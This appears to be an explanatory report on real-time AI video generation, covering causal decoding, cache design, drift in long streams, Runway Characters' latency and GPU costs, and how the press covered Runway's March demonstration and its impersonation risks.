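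*LongForcing* reaches a similar compromise in a different way. Its early stages use 81-frame clips for the smaller of its two models, and only the final distillation uses 321 frames, with a teacher that can assess a sequence of that length. On five-second clips, its VBench quality score was less than one point higher than that of the method it builds on. Nearly all of the benefit appeared in minute-long interactive streams, where the score for following the user's actions rose by 23.9 points, or 37 per cent.

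### The key-value cache and the causal decoder

The key-value cache saves a causal model from processing the whole history again for each new frame, which would take most of its time even with few passes. In attention, each token has a key, which describes what information it holds, and a value, which is the information itself. The model compares a new token's query with all the keys and collects the values whose keys match best. Later frames can't affect earlier ones in a causal model, so the system can store a finished frame's keys and values once and reuse them. A full-attention model can't do this, since every pass changes every frame.

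The cache in Runway Characters has 5,788 slots, each for one token, according to Agarwal and colleagues. The system permanently fills 1,246 of them at the start of a conversation. The rest hold the latent frame the model is working on and the five before it, at 757 tokens each. Those five amount to 20 visible frames, so apart from the permanent slots, the model has direct access to less than a second of the preceding video.

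That may be enough for a face in conversation, where the permanent slots can preserve the person's appearance. A world model needs a much longer memory. Runway's more general method from September keeps all the generated latent frames in context to preserve quality, but the context can't grow forever. At the frame size used in Characters, one minute of video would add about 272,000 tokens, 47 times the capacity of that system's whole cache.

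The common solution is a rolling cache, which drops the oldest frame when a new one is added. Huang and colleagues found that the simple version caused severe flicker. The first latent frame in their base model represents a single picture, while the later ones each represent several, and the model had never been trained without that first frame. They fixed this by hiding the first frame during part of the training.

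The decoder has to be causal too, or viewers will have to wait to see frames the model has already finished. CausVid's decoder, for example, needed five latent frames before it could produce any picture, and its developers estimated that a frame-by-frame decoder could cut the delay to about a tenth. Runway's video and audio decoders are both causal and produce output as the latent frames arrive. In Characters, the decoder also runs on its own GPU, so it can turn one latent frame into pictures while three other GPUs work on the next.

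### A worked example

This example is illustrative and does not describe any particular Runway model. A five-second clip at 24 frames a second has 120 frames. If each latent frame represents four of them, the clip has 30 latent frames. One unit of work is one denoising pass over one latent frame.

| Model | Units before the first picture | Units for the whole clip |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, 50 passes | 1,500 | 1,500 |
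| Full attention, 4 passes | 120 | 120 |
| Causal, 50 passes | 50 | 1,500 |
| Causal, 4 passes | 4 | 120 |

The ordinary clip model needs 30 × 50 = 1,500 units of work before it can show anything, and the causal four-pass model needs 4. Of that 375-fold difference, a factor of 30 comes from generating frames in order and a factor of 12.5 from distillation. Only distillation reduces the total work. Causal generation shows the first frame sooner, but on its own the stream would fall further behind with every frame.

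The actual speed-up can differ a lot from 375. The count treats all units as equally expensive, although a GPU often works more efficiently on 30 latent frames at once than on one. It leaves out the time for reading the cache, and the extra run of the network with which CausVid and Self Forcing store each finished frame. It also ignores a common technique called guidance, which runs a clip model twice per pass to make it follow the prompt more closely and would double the 1,500. And it covers only denoising, which is one part of the wait:

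time to first frame = sending the request + queue + reading the prompt and image + (number of passes × time per pass) + decoding + buffering + delivery to the screen

The model makes four passes for each latent frame, which becomes four pictures. To keep up with playback at 24 frames a second, it has 166.7 milliseconds per latent frame, or 41.7 milliseconds per pass. To produce a first frame within 100 milliseconds, it would have to finish each pass in less than 25 milliseconds, even if nothing else added to the delay. The 100-millisecond start is therefore harder to achieve than 24 frames a second for a model built like this one.

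The other terms also add time. In Characters, decoding alone took a median of 117 milliseconds on an H100, and a new session needed 5.4 to 9.9 seconds before it released any frames. If the March model was similar, it must have had a much faster decoder or faster chips, and Runway must have prepared the session before timing began.

Making the first frame appear sooner can slow down the rest. Huang and colleagues tested one version that generated one latent frame at a time and another that generated three. The one-frame version started after 0.45 seconds instead of 0.69, but it generated only 8.9 frames a second for video that plays at 16, so only the three-frame version ran in real time.

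### Faults that remain in long streams

On-policy training has reduced drift but not eliminated it. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that quality still fell in videos much longer than those used in training, and *Rolling Forcing* (2025) reports that errors accumulate severely beyond that length. As a video drifts, colours may become too strong, detail may blur, or a person's face may gradually turn into someone else's. *ABot-World-0* (2026) adds that movement can slow down until the picture freezes.

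Drift may not show in a short demonstration. *Helios* (2026) reports that a stream that will drift looks normal at first, and then its colours shift sharply. To prevent this, *Helios* keeps the first frame permanently in the model's context as an anchor. Runway also conditions each step on the first frame, which should limit drift in the same way.

Researchers disagree about whether exposure bias fully explains colour shift and blurring. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) cites cases in which both persisted after training had removed the mismatch between real and generated context. If that is right, more on-policy training won't be enough to eliminate them.

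*WorldRoamBench* (2026), a test for interactive world models, has one of the better measures of drift. It compares the best and worst stretches of a stream instead of the beginning and end, because models often collapse in the middle and partly recover. *LongForcing* reports drift scores for several models, each run on this test for 60 seconds, but its scores also penalise a model for streams in which the controls failed. The last column below removes that penalty, using the paper's formula.

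| Model | Streams with working controls | Published drift score | Drift without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 (Google DeepMind) | 79.8% | 32.1 | 14.9% |
| HappyOyster | 97.0% | 20.6 | 18.1% |
| *LongForcing* | 87.9% | 31.9 | 22.5% |
| LingBot-World v2 | 40.4% | 68.8 | 22.6% |
| HY-World 1.5 | 29.3% | 79.5 | 29.9% |

*LongForcing* appears to drift less than half as much as LingBot-World v2, but almost all of the difference comes from a penalty tied to the controls, and without it the two are level. In all five models, the worst stretch of a single minute was roughly 15 to 30 per cent less visually appealing than the best. *LongForcing* also reports streams of up to 24 hours, but presents them only as sample pictures.

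Methods that reduce drift tend to cause other problems. A picture that hardly moves is easy to keep stable, and when *Ms. Forcing* (2026) changed the training of an existing model to get more movement, the model's motion score rose from 33.67 to 51.80 but its drift also increased. *Recency Forcing* (2026) compares minute-long videos from several methods. The one with a permanent anchor drifted less but started to repeat itself, another had motion blur, and in a third the subject slowly changed. The paper finds no such faults in its own method, but this is not an independent comparison. Some systems periodically clear the cache to remove accumulated errors. *Goodbye Drift* (2026) reports that this also erases the model's memory of the scene, so an object may jump to a new position or turn into a different object.

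*StableWorld* (2026) tested a self-forcing model and found that it rarely collapsed when the scene changed often, but clearly collapsed when the scene stayed in one place with little movement. Runway's March demonstration showed a similar scene, with a woman posing in front of a steady camera. Such a scene may be hard to keep stable for ten minutes, even though it is easy to generate for ten seconds.

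Runway has tested Characters in conversations of that length to see whether storing the cache in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers made lip movements less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that it did in four sessions for each version, but they did not measure whether the face still looked like the same person at the end.

*WorldProbe* (2026) finds that newer world models degrade more slowly than older ones and seldom collapse completely, but that the content of a scene deteriorates more than its visual quality. The limited cache is part of the reason. *The Past Frames the Future* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in these models, gives the example of a door that the user opened earlier. Once that moment has left the model's context, nothing ensures that the door stays open.

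Models can also be slow to react to new instructions. *StreamAV-Bench* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems that generate video with sound, giving them a new instruction every 30 seconds for three minutes. It found drift, and no link between success in carrying out an instruction and speed in doing so. Some methods reduce errors by working on several future frames at once, which slows the reaction further because the next moment is already partly generated when the user asks for something else.

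Runway lists long sessions and legible text among the unsolved problems of its Solaris model. For screens with a lot of writing, Alaluf and colleagues suggest briefly pausing the stream and using an image model to draw the page.

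## Published measurements of speed, hardware and cost

The only speed figure Runway has published for its March model is a first frame in under 100 milliseconds. It has published far more about Runway Characters, including Agarwal and colleagues' timings of nearly every stage of the system and seven weeks of records from real use. The Characters model has about 57 billion parameters, makes four denoising passes and needs four H100 GPUs for each user. The March model may have been quite different, but Characters is the best available evidence of what a large live video model needs.

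### One chunk every 166.7 milliseconds

Characters has to finish a chunk of four frames every 166.7 milliseconds, on average, throughout a conversation to keep up with playback at 24 frames a second. The player keeps only a few finished chunks in reserve. If generation falls behind by more than that reserve, the picture freezes and the voice stops too, because each frame carries its own part of the audio.

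Companies that run language models keep costs down by batching, or processing many users' requests together so that the GPU loads the model's weights once for all of them. Batching would hardly help here, because a single conversation already pushes the GPUs to about two-thirds of their peak speed during the largest multiplications. Adding a second user would nearly double the time per chunk, so each user needs a separate set of GPUs.

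### From 240.9 to 147.4 milliseconds

Runway launched Characters with eight H100s for each user. When its engineers ran the launch software on four, denoising a chunk took 240.9 milliseconds and the system produced only 16.4 frames a second. They cut the denoising time to 159.3 milliseconds with the same chips, model and four passes.

Most of the saving came from the key-value cache. The network has 60 layers and makes four passes, so it reads a cache 240 times for every chunk. Only 757 of the 5,788 entries are new each time, but the launch software processed all 5,788 on every reading. It recalculated each entry's position in the video and converted the whole cache to 8-bit numbers. It also copied the stored frames along by one place whenever a new one arrived. This work took 69.7 milliseconds, or 29 per cent of the total.

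The new software calculates an entry's position and converts it to 8 bits only once, when the entry goes into the cache. It writes each new frame over the oldest one, so nothing else has to move. With these changes, upkeep fell to 6.2 milliseconds.

The new design causes a short delay every 42 chunks, or about every seven seconds, when the system has to renumber the stored frames. That chunk takes 263 milliseconds. In a simulation, a player with one finished chunk in reserve did not stall. Without the reserve, it froze for about a tenth of a second roughly ten times a minute, which an average frame rate can hide.

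A second change cut the time to 147.4 milliseconds. Three of the four GPUs share the work of each layer, so they have to add their partial results before starting the next one. The launch software finished each multiplication before it began this exchange. The new routine sends each piece of the result as soon as it is ready, while the GPUs calculate the rest.

Together, software improvements made denoising 1.63 times as fast on the same hardware. It is hard to know how much of the March model's speed came from Vera Rubin, because Runway may have improved its software at the same time.

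Runway checked for a loss of quality by generating 53 test clips with the old and new versions and scoring how well the lips matched the speech. The two versions' scores differed no more than scores from repeated runs of the same version. The test did not cover other aspects of the picture.

Doubling the number of H100s from four to eight increased speed by only 25 per cent, because the decoder still ran on one GPU. With the 159.3-millisecond version of the software, four GPUs produced a chunk every 161.0 milliseconds and eight produced one every 128.7 milliseconds.

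### The production record

Between 16 August and 4 October 2026, 99.45 per cent of the sessions that streamed for at least a second averaged more than 23.5 frames a second. Runway also checked the timing of every fifth frame, and 99.84 per cent of those went out within ten milliseconds of schedule. These are strong results for a system in everyday use, but Runway took the measurements on its own servers, so they would not capture a freeze caused by a user's internet connection. The company did not publish the number of sessions.

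At 159.3 milliseconds, the system could sustain 24.5 frames a second, 2 per cent above the target. The faster routine for exchanging results raised this to 26.4, but Runway had to switch it off at the end of August because servers were running out of memory after a software upgrade. The routine reserved new memory for every different length of prompt, which Runway's tests had missed because they always used the same prompt.

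Runway fixed the fault and restored the routine on 8 October. In each of the five weeks before that, between 7 and 23 per cent of sessions averaged 24 frames a second or less, compared with 0.7 per cent in the 15 days afterwards. The fault went unnoticed until real users entered more varied prompts, so a short demonstration with chosen prompts, like the one in March, could also fail to reveal such a problem.

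### The delays in a live conversation

Agarwal and colleagues report several delays for Characters, all of them longer than the 100 milliseconds in the March headline:

| What Runway timed | Delay |
|---|---|
| From the server starting a new session to the release of frames | 5.4–9.9 s |
| From a chunk's audio arriving to its frames being ready, in a benchmark | 293 ms (median) |
| From the first sound of a reply to the first speaking frame leaving the server | 493 ms (median) |
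| From the user's last word to the user hearing the reply | 2.13 s (median) |
| From the signal that the user has interrupted to the last frame of the old reply | 0.78 s (median) |

The start of a session is slow because the system has to process the character's picture and the prompt, then fill the cache. The first six chunks alone take 4.0 to 4.5 seconds because they run without some of the optimisations used later. Any time in a queue adds to the delay. Startup happens only once per session, so it does not rule out a first frame within 100 milliseconds if Runway prepares the session in advance.

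The 2.13 seconds is the length of a conversational turn. A voice agent from another company takes about 1.42 seconds of it to detect that the user has finished and begin a spoken reply. Runway's own system adds about half a second, and network delivery adds about 0.19 seconds. The March demonstration used written prompts, so it had no equivalent of the voice agent. People answer one another after about 0.2 seconds on average, so a conversation with a character still has noticeable pauses. A faster video model would remove only a small part of them.

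The 293-millisecond figure is the most comparable to the March claim because it covers only the time from new input to finished frames, but it is almost three times as long as the time claimed in March. Denoising takes more than half of it and decoding most of the rest. Faster hardware could plausibly explain the gap. Using the same model on eight B200s, chips from the generation before Rubin, Runway cut the time per chunk to 65.5 milliseconds.

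### Frame rate is a poor guide to responsiveness

Apple has published a system built to respond quickly. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures response delay instead of frame rate, because a model that makes 30 frames in one batch every second still keeps the user waiting a second. The target was less than 50 milliseconds, since people begin to notice delays at about 50 to 60 milliseconds.

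They began with Causal Forcing++, the fastest comparable model they could find, which has 1.3 billion parameters. It took 271.8 milliseconds to generate a four-frame chunk on one B200:

| Stage | Causal Forcing++ | FastFrames |
|---|---|---|
| Two denoising passes | 83.2 ms | 32.8 ms |
| Updating the cache | 41.6 ms | about 2 ms |
| Decoding into pictures | 147 ms | about 1 ms |
| Total | 271.8 ms | about 36 ms |

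The decoder took more than half of the time. It has only 73 million parameters but does much of its computation at full picture size. Denoising, the stage most research tries to speed up, took less than a third. Chou and colleagues replaced the decoder with a network that does nearly all its computation on the small compressed grid and expands the result in one final step. They also trained a small network to update the cache, which had previously required an extra run of the whole model.

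The faster version scored 84.23 on VBench, against 84.11 for the original, but the old decoder's pictures scored higher on some other automated measures. A larger version with 14 billion parameters took 158 milliseconds on one B200 and 45 on eight.

A user might wait somewhat longer than 36 milliseconds, because the figure excludes internet delay and an instruction that arrives just after the system starts a chunk has to wait for that chunk to finish. FastFrames also runs at 832 × 480, less than half as many pixels as 720p, so the results do not show that an HD system can respond as quickly.

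Apple's researchers then asked people to steer a different model, LingBot, from a starting view to a target view within 30 seconds. Participants tried the official version, which took 842 milliseconds to respond, and a version using the FastFrames methods, which took 52. They judged the faster version more responsive in 72 per cent of 74 responses and the official version more responsive in 9 per cent, but they got about equally close to the target with both.

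### Other live systems

The same researchers timed several well-known models on one B200 and found that a model with a high frame rate can still respond slowly. *Helios*, a 14-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, runs at 19.5 frames a second on the H100. Its developers cut the number of denoising steps for each segment from 50 to 3, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance's open-weight Helios model brings minute-long AI video generation*. Chou and colleagues still measured a response delay of 2.5 seconds on the newer B200.

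The system most like the March demonstration comes from the AI company Reka. Reka's *Real-Time Video Generation* describes a 30-billion-parameter model that streams 720p video at 24 frames a second and accepts new written instructions as it runs. The original model needed more than 100 passes for each segment of video. Working with NVIDIA, Reka used distillation and other changes to make it 11.8 times as fast, and it now runs on a single server of H100s. The system is in closed beta, and Reka has not published how long a new instruction takes to appear in the video. The delay depends partly on segment length, because each segment continues from the last frame of the previous one.

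*RTFM* (2025), from the world-model developer World Labs, generates new views as the user moves through a scene, and runs at what the company calls "interactive framerates" on one H100. To limit computation, it stores the position and direction of every earlier view and retrieves only the views near the user's current position. World Labs opened it to the public in a web browser but did not state the model's size, resolution, exact frame rate or delay.

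| System | Parameters | Resolution | Hardware per stream | Frame rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, March 2026 | not stated | "HD" | Vera Rubin, number of GPUs not stated | not stated | under 100 ms to first frame |
| Runway Characters | about 57 billion | 704 × 1088 | four H100s | 24 fps | 293 ms from audio to frames |
| FastFrames, small | 1.3 billion | 832 × 480 | one B200 | 28 four-frame chunks a second | 36 ms response |
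| FastFrames, large | 14 billion | 832 × 480 | eight B200s | 22 four-frame chunks a second | 45 ms response |
| Reka's model | 30 billion | 720p | one H100 server | 24 fps | not stated |
| RTFM | not stated | not stated | one H100 | "interactive" | not stated |
| *Helios* | 14 billion | about 480p in the delay test | one H100 for frame rate, one B200 for delay | 19.5 fps | 2,544 ms response |
| Krea Realtime | 14 billion | about 480p in the delay test | one B200 | 11 fps | 1,675 ms response |

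### Whether Runway was first

New Atlas called the March model the first AI video tool that seemed to start streaming instantly in high definition. The claim would be wrong without the words "instantly" and "high definition", because other companies had already released real-time models. World Labs put RTFM online on 16 October 2025, five months before the demonstration, and the design software company Krea released its own real-time model four days later. *Krea Realtime 14B* (Millon, 2025) compares Krea's model with existing open real-time models based on smaller networks, so Krea's was not the first either.

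Runway was also not the first to generate HD video live. Agarwal and colleagues cite Seaweed APT2, a 2025 research system with 8 billion parameters that streamed 720p video at 24 frames a second on eight H100s. Runway may still have been the first to combine HD video with a first frame in under 100 milliseconds, but this can't be confirmed because the published figures include no comparable start-up delay for RTFM or Seaweed APT2.

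### How much computation a stream needs

Runway's paper makes it possible to estimate how demanding live video is for a Rubin GPU. Characters needs about 373 trillion calculations for each four-frame chunk, or 93.3 trillion (93.3 TFLOP) for each frame. At 24 frames a second, this comes to:

93.3 TFLOP × 24 = 2,239 TFLOP per second, or about 2.24 PFLOPS

That is more than one H100 can do even in theory, as its peak with 8-bit numbers is 1.98 PFLOPS. A Rubin GPU has several advertised peaks, which NVIDIA lists by number format:

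| Format on one Rubin GPU | Stated peak | Share needed for one Characters stream |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, skipping some zeros | 50 PFLOPS | 4.5% |
| 4-bit, no skipping | 35 PFLOPS | 6.4% |
| 8-bit, no skipping | 17.5 PFLOPS | 12.8% |
| 16-bit, no skipping | 4 PFLOPS | 56% |

Characters uses 8-bit numbers for most of its work, so the third row is the right one for comparison. The three H100s that do the denoising for Characters reach about 40 per cent of their peak speed. At the same share of its own peak, a Rubin GPU could handle the denoising for about three streams, and it would also have to do the decoding. Serving nearly eight users would require it to run at its full peak, which chips rarely come close to.

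Even three may be optimistic. A live model works on one small chunk of video at a time, which may not be enough to fully use a large GPU. When Agarwal and colleagues moved Characters from H100s to B200s, which are a generation newer, they still needed three GPUs, down from four. They also tried running the denoising and decoding for one stream on two B200s, with the denoising split across both, but this missed the real-time deadline.

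They did meet it on two B200s by switching to 4-bit numbers, the format behind NVIDIA's largest figures, but the pictures then differed too much from the normal output. The squared error was about twice that between two ordinary runs, and they treated the result as a limit on speed rather than a usable setting. Other models may tolerate 4-bit numbers better, especially if developers train them for the format.

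The March model's size is unknown, so these figures do not establish its requirements. If it was like Characters but ran at 1080p, it would have had 2.7 times as many pixels and needed at least 6.1 PFLOPS. That is 35 per cent of a Rubin GPU's 8-bit peak, close to the share that Runway achieved on H100s. One Rubin GPU might just have been enough to run such a model, with a second for the decoder.

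Parameter count alone is not enough to predict how much computation a model needs per frame. A 14-billion-parameter avatar model that Runway tested needed 166 TFLOP per frame, far more than the 57-billion-parameter Characters at the same resolution. The main reason is probably that Characters compresses video more heavily. Each of its tokens represents about 1,000 pixels, compared with 256 for FastFrames and other models based on Wan 2.1.

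The avatar model, Live Avatar, generated 6.3 frames a second at Characters' resolution on the same four H100s. At its usual, lower resolution, it generated 21.3 frames a second with a delay of 1.43 seconds. Part of the delay arises because each GPU carries out one denoising pass and then hands the chunk of video to the next. This keeps every GPU busy but makes each chunk wait at every stage. Runway ran the comparison itself and did not compare picture quality. It used four GPUs, although Live Avatar's developers recommend five.

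### What an hour of live video costs

The implied rental price of an H100 was $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A Characters session uses four H100s, so an hour of conversation costs about $11.80 in GPU time, or 20 cents a minute. With the eight GPUs that Runway used at launch, an hour would cost $23.60.

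GPU rental prices vary a good deal with the type of rental. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives separate October figures for completed rentals and advertised rates. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reported that the cloud company Nebius raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. One-year contracts cost less, at $2.35 in March according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

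| H100 price | One GPU for an hour | One Characters session for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $9.40 |
| Completed rentals, mid-October | $2.74 | $10.96 |
| Implied price, 28 November | $2.95 | $11.80 |
| Median advertised rate, mid-October | $3.53 | $14.12 |
| Nebius list price, from 1 October | $4.50 | $18.00 |

A reasonable estimate for the GPUs alone is therefore $9 to $18 an hour. Runway must pay more than that if its GPU prices are similar, because it has to keep spare GPUs running. A new server process takes a median of 6.5 minutes to get ready, much longer than a typical conversation, so Runway can't wait for a user to arrive before starting one. If the GPUs were busy half the time, the $11.80 would double. The voice agent and the network cost extra.

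The price of older chips has not fallen as newer ones arrive. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the H100's rental price rose 22 per cent in a month, to $3.28 on 7 September, and linked the rise to a shortage of newer chips. Estimates of the cost of live video could therefore be out of date within weeks.

Newer hardware does not always make live video cheaper. Three B200s can run Characters, but at the late-November price of $9.52 each, they would cost $28.56 an hour, more than twice as much as four H100s. The H100s were also cheaper at the September prices and at Nebius' list prices. A Rubin GPU serving one user would have to rent for less than $11.80 an hour to be cheaper than the H100s. That is only about a dollar more than the price of the B300, a recent Blackwell chip. The Rubin GPU would be much more likely to be cheaper if it could serve two or three users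 at once.

The cost of the March demonstration depends even more on the number of GPUs. If the model used all 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack, one stream would have cost $212 an hour even at the hourly price of an H100, but a stream that needed only one or two GPUs could have been cheap enough for an ordinary product.

### When customers could rent Vera Rubin

In June 2026, three months after Runway's demonstration, the AI cloud company CoreWeave became the first cloud provider to get a Vera Rubin rack running and validate it. By late July, NVIDIA had reported racks at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, and the London start-up Ineffable Intelligence had early access through Google.

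Wider access began in the autumn. CoreWeave announced on 1 October that the NVL72 was available in its cloud (Patrizio, 2026, *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*). By 3 October, the coding company Cognition was already using the platform for its AI agent Devin (Jin, 2026, *Покупать физический сервер необязательно*). Amazon, the largest cloud provider, announced on 1 December that its customers could use the racks too (Buck, 2026, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*).

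Customers can now test live video on Rubin, the hardware that Runway used, but the main published results so far are for language models. Running DeepSeek-R1, a text model, CoreWeave measured ten times as many tokens per megawatt as on the previous generation. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports a gain of up to 30 times in work per watt on recorded coding sessions. Much of that gain comes from sharing the hardware efficiently among many requests, which a live video model with one user per set of GPUs can't do in the same way. Runway's paper, published eight months after the demonstration, includes measurements on H100s and B200s but none on Rubin.

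## How the press reported it: hopes and fears

In March, reporters had one speed figure and no independent tests, so many wrote about what real-time video generation might lead to. Most of the coverage came from technology and photography sites and a few newsletters. It is good evidence of how people understood the demonstration, but not of what the model could do.

Much of the coverage goes back to Interesting Engineering. The extract of its report that Schonauer reprinted in April opens with the idea that speed "may matter just as much as realism" in AI video. Both PetaPixel and PhotoWorkout's *Runway and NVIDIA Demonstrate AI Video Generation in Real Time* credit the warning about drifting characters to that report, so finding the warning on two photography sites doesn't mean that two reporters checked it.

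New Atlas worked from Runway's own material. DevX's *Real-Time Video AI Debuts With Sub-100ms Latency* is largely a rewrite of the New Atlas article. gentic.news' *Text-to-Video Model Achieves Sub-100ms Prompt-to-Output Latency* is an AI-generated report based on a single post on X. The other accounts are RCTV's weekly roundup, the Creators Toolbox newsletter item *Runway announces "Real-Time Video Model*, and aiproductivity.ai's *Runway and Nvidia Demo Real-Time AI Video Generation Under 100ms*.

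### What each outlet stressed

| Outlet | Hopes | Fears |
|---|---|---|
| New Atlas | virtual-reality games that respond to the player | live video tailored to persuade the person watching |
| PetaPixel | live broadcasts with AI characters, games | scams by someone controlling an avatar |
| PhotoWorkout | previews for photographers' clients, games, film backdrops | impersonation on video calls |
| DevX | games, streaming, teaching, sketching film shots | misleading clips, use of people's likeness without consent |
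| RCTV | game scenes, live streaming, lasting AI characters | none linked to the demonstration |
| aiproductivity.ai | directing a video while it runs | none |
| Creators Toolbox | games, live production, virtual reality | none |
| gentic.news | live content, interactive media, quick prototypes | none |

The four outlets that raised fears also described benefits. New Atlas mentioned both in its headline, "for better and worse", and PetaPixel did so in its opening paragraph. The other four, which wrote mainly for people who make or follow AI products, treated the demonstration as good news. RCTV's roundup also covered a draft US Senate bill that would strip legal protection from platforms that knowingly host AI deepfakes of real people, but did not connect it with Runway's model.

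The most common hope was for games, which are also among the uses that most need live generation. Other suggestions depend on it much less. A reader commenting on the New Atlas article pointed out that a film made to order doesn't need to be generated almost instantly, since the viewer can wait. The same is true of much of what PhotoWorkout proposed for photographers, such as a short video that shows a client the mood of a planned shoot. An ordinary clip model can already do this, though a faster tool would be more pleasant to use.

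Live generation matters when a fake has to react to its audience, as in the scams PetaPixel described or the persuasion New Atlas imagined, in which a system reads the viewer's body language and adjusts what it shows. It matters less for DevX's warning that misleading clips could spread faster, because someone who wants to post a false clip can wait a minute for it.

The press mostly raised advertising as a question. On 17 April, the day after running the Interesting Engineering extract, Schonauer (2026) repeated it in *What We Learned This Week* and asked in the headline whether the model would "Change the Advertising Game". PhotoWorkout suggested that a model could customise social media video for each viewer as they watch, but it gave no example of a company planning to do this.

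### Whom the reporters quoted

None of the eight outlets quoted an independent expert on the demonstration. PetaPixel wrote that "others say" the technology will make fakes harder to spot, without naming anyone. The gentic.news report was based on an X post by Kimmonismus, whom the site describes as an AI researcher, but the post contributed only the speed claim and a comparison with slower models.

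The executives' quotations in the coverage all predate the demonstration. PhotoWorkout quoted Valenzuela calling GWM-1 "our first step" towards models that understand the world, and Kerris describing "a new era of AI". Both come from Runway's 5 January announcement about the port and GWM-1. PhotoWorkout placed Valenzuela's remark directly after its description of the GTC demonstration, so a reader would naturally take it as a comment on the new model.

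RCTV's quotation from Valenzuela about the Rubin CPX chip is older still, from a press release that NVIDIA (2025) issued on 9 September 2025, six months before GTC. The quotation was a prediction even about that chip, because NVIDIA did not expect to sell it until the end of 2026.

DevX reported that a "presenter" at the demonstration had warned the audience about a world "full of AI bullshit". The words come from the opening of the New Atlas article, where the writer was giving a personal opinion. DevX thus turned a journalist's complaint into a warning from an apparent insider. It also left out Runway, NVIDIA and GTC, and placed the event at "an undisclosed venue".

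According to jerrodlew's newsletter, the film producer Kathleen Kennedy described at the New York summit how Lucasfilm uses Runway to plan, budget and schedule large productions. The newsletter concludes that the debate over whether Hollywood will adopt AI is over. Kennedy's account is evidence that a major studio found Runway's existing tools useful, but it doesn't show whether a studio needs video that responds live.

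### How the errors spread

Ambiguous wording may have led to some mistakes. RCTV wrote that Gen-4.5 was running on Vera Rubin "ahead of its public release", which would have been true if "its" meant Vera Rubin. But RCTV took it to mean Gen-4.5, which Runway already offered on all its paid plans, and advised readers to watch for an announcement of the model as it moved "toward release". This explanation of the error is only a guess. RCTV also based a prediction on the error, that Runway would design its next commercial model for Vera Rubin from the start.

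Reports began to confuse the port with the demonstration in January, before the demonstration had taken place, when TestingCatalog called Gen-4.5 a real-time model. Kerris's summit talk, which Runway later wrote up, made the two easier to confuse, and jerrodlew's report from the summit treated them as a single event.

PhotoWorkout distinguished the two events but drew a doubtful conclusion from the port. It argued that because Gen-4.5 had moved to Vera Rubin in a day, the infrastructure for selling the new model was probably "already in place". Runway had encouraged this reading in January when it said the port confirmed that Rubin was ready for production work "at scale". A quick port is evidence that the software is compatible, but it doesn't show that data centres have the hardware. RCTV correctly reported that cloud providers did not have Rubin racks yet.

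The aiproductivity.ai article may have copied from New Atlas, since both call the rack's processors "Vero CPUs" instead of Vera CPUs. New Atlas also listed 54 terabytes of memory for the CPUs and 20.7 for the GPUs, nearly 75 in all, while aiproductivity.ai gave the CPU figure as the total, "over 54TB of combined memory". If aiproductivity.ai did rely on New Atlas, its date for the demonstration, 18 March, is weaker evidence than it looks. New Atlas wrote only that the event took place "yesterday", so the date may be the day before the New Atlas article appeared.

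Some of the more careful reporting came from small outlets. Creators Toolbox correctly described the model as a research preview built with NVIDIA, with no price or release date. DevX made mistakes about who did what, but it was the only outlet to explain that a fast first frame is different from a steady frame rate. It also called for tests of long sessions and of the full delay a user experiences.

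### "Faster than a blink"

Five of the outlets compared the model's speed with a blink. PetaPixel called the delay "a literal blink of an eye", and PhotoWorkout called it "faster than a human blink". New Atlas and RCTV said a blink lasts 100 to 400 milliseconds, and aiproductivity.ai said about 150. The comparison is correct on any of these figures.

A blink is a poor measure of what a user would notice, however, because its length is not the shortest delay a person can detect. RCTV confused the two when it placed the demonstration "at the floor of human perception". Apple's researchers put the threshold at 50 to 60 milliseconds, so a response that took 90 milliseconds could still feel slightly late.

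The comparison also covers only the wait before the video starts. A scammer could start the software before placing a call, and a player will put up with a short wait before a game begins. Both would care more about how quickly the video responds to their input once it is running.

A related comparison, between the time for a complete clip and the time to first frame, exaggerated the gain in speed. gentic.news divided a typical wait of 30 seconds by 0.1 seconds and reported a 300-fold improvement. A model that generates at playback speed still needs about ten seconds to deliver a ten-second clip, so the gain for the whole clip is only threefold. PhotoWorkout made the same mistake when it listed Runway's 100 milliseconds beside 15 to 60 seconds per clip for OpenAI's Sora. The main change is that the viewer can watch the clip, and perhaps intervene, while the model generates it.

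### The argument for alarm

None of the outlets set out its fears as a full argument. PhotoWorkout came closest, with the claim that a model fast enough for video calls could allow impersonation on a scale "we haven't seen before". To reach that conclusion, one has to accept five premises:

1. The model can show a real person of the criminal's choosing.
2. It can respond to the victim during a call.
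3. Criminals can get access to it and afford it.
4. It gives them something that their current tools lack.
5. Victims won't recognise the fake, and technical checks won't catch it.

The coverage gave some evidence that the model could show a specific person. New Atlas reported that the video started from a still image, and inferred that future fakes would start from real pictures. But the woman in the demonstration was generated, and no outlet reported a test with a photograph of a real person. The warning about drift is another reason for doubt, since a fake is less useful to an impersonator if its face slowly stops resembling the victim's boss or daughter. PetaPixel's scenario of a person controlling an avatar would avoid this problem if the avatar were an invented stranger, as it could be in a romance scam.

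PetaPixel's pictures and captions gave better evidence that the model could respond, because they showed a figure carrying out typed directions. On a video call, the figure would also have to speak, with lips that match the words, and react to what the other person has just said. None of the outlets described sound or conversation in the demonstration.

Press reports on access and cost gave good reason, in March, to doubt that criminals would be using the model within weeks. New Atlas noted that the model ran on a Vera Rubin system with 72 GPUs, and concluded that it was "not in the hands of the spammers and scammers yet". According to aiproductivity.ai, the hardware wasn't available to rent from Amazon's cloud service, and Runway had not announced a product.

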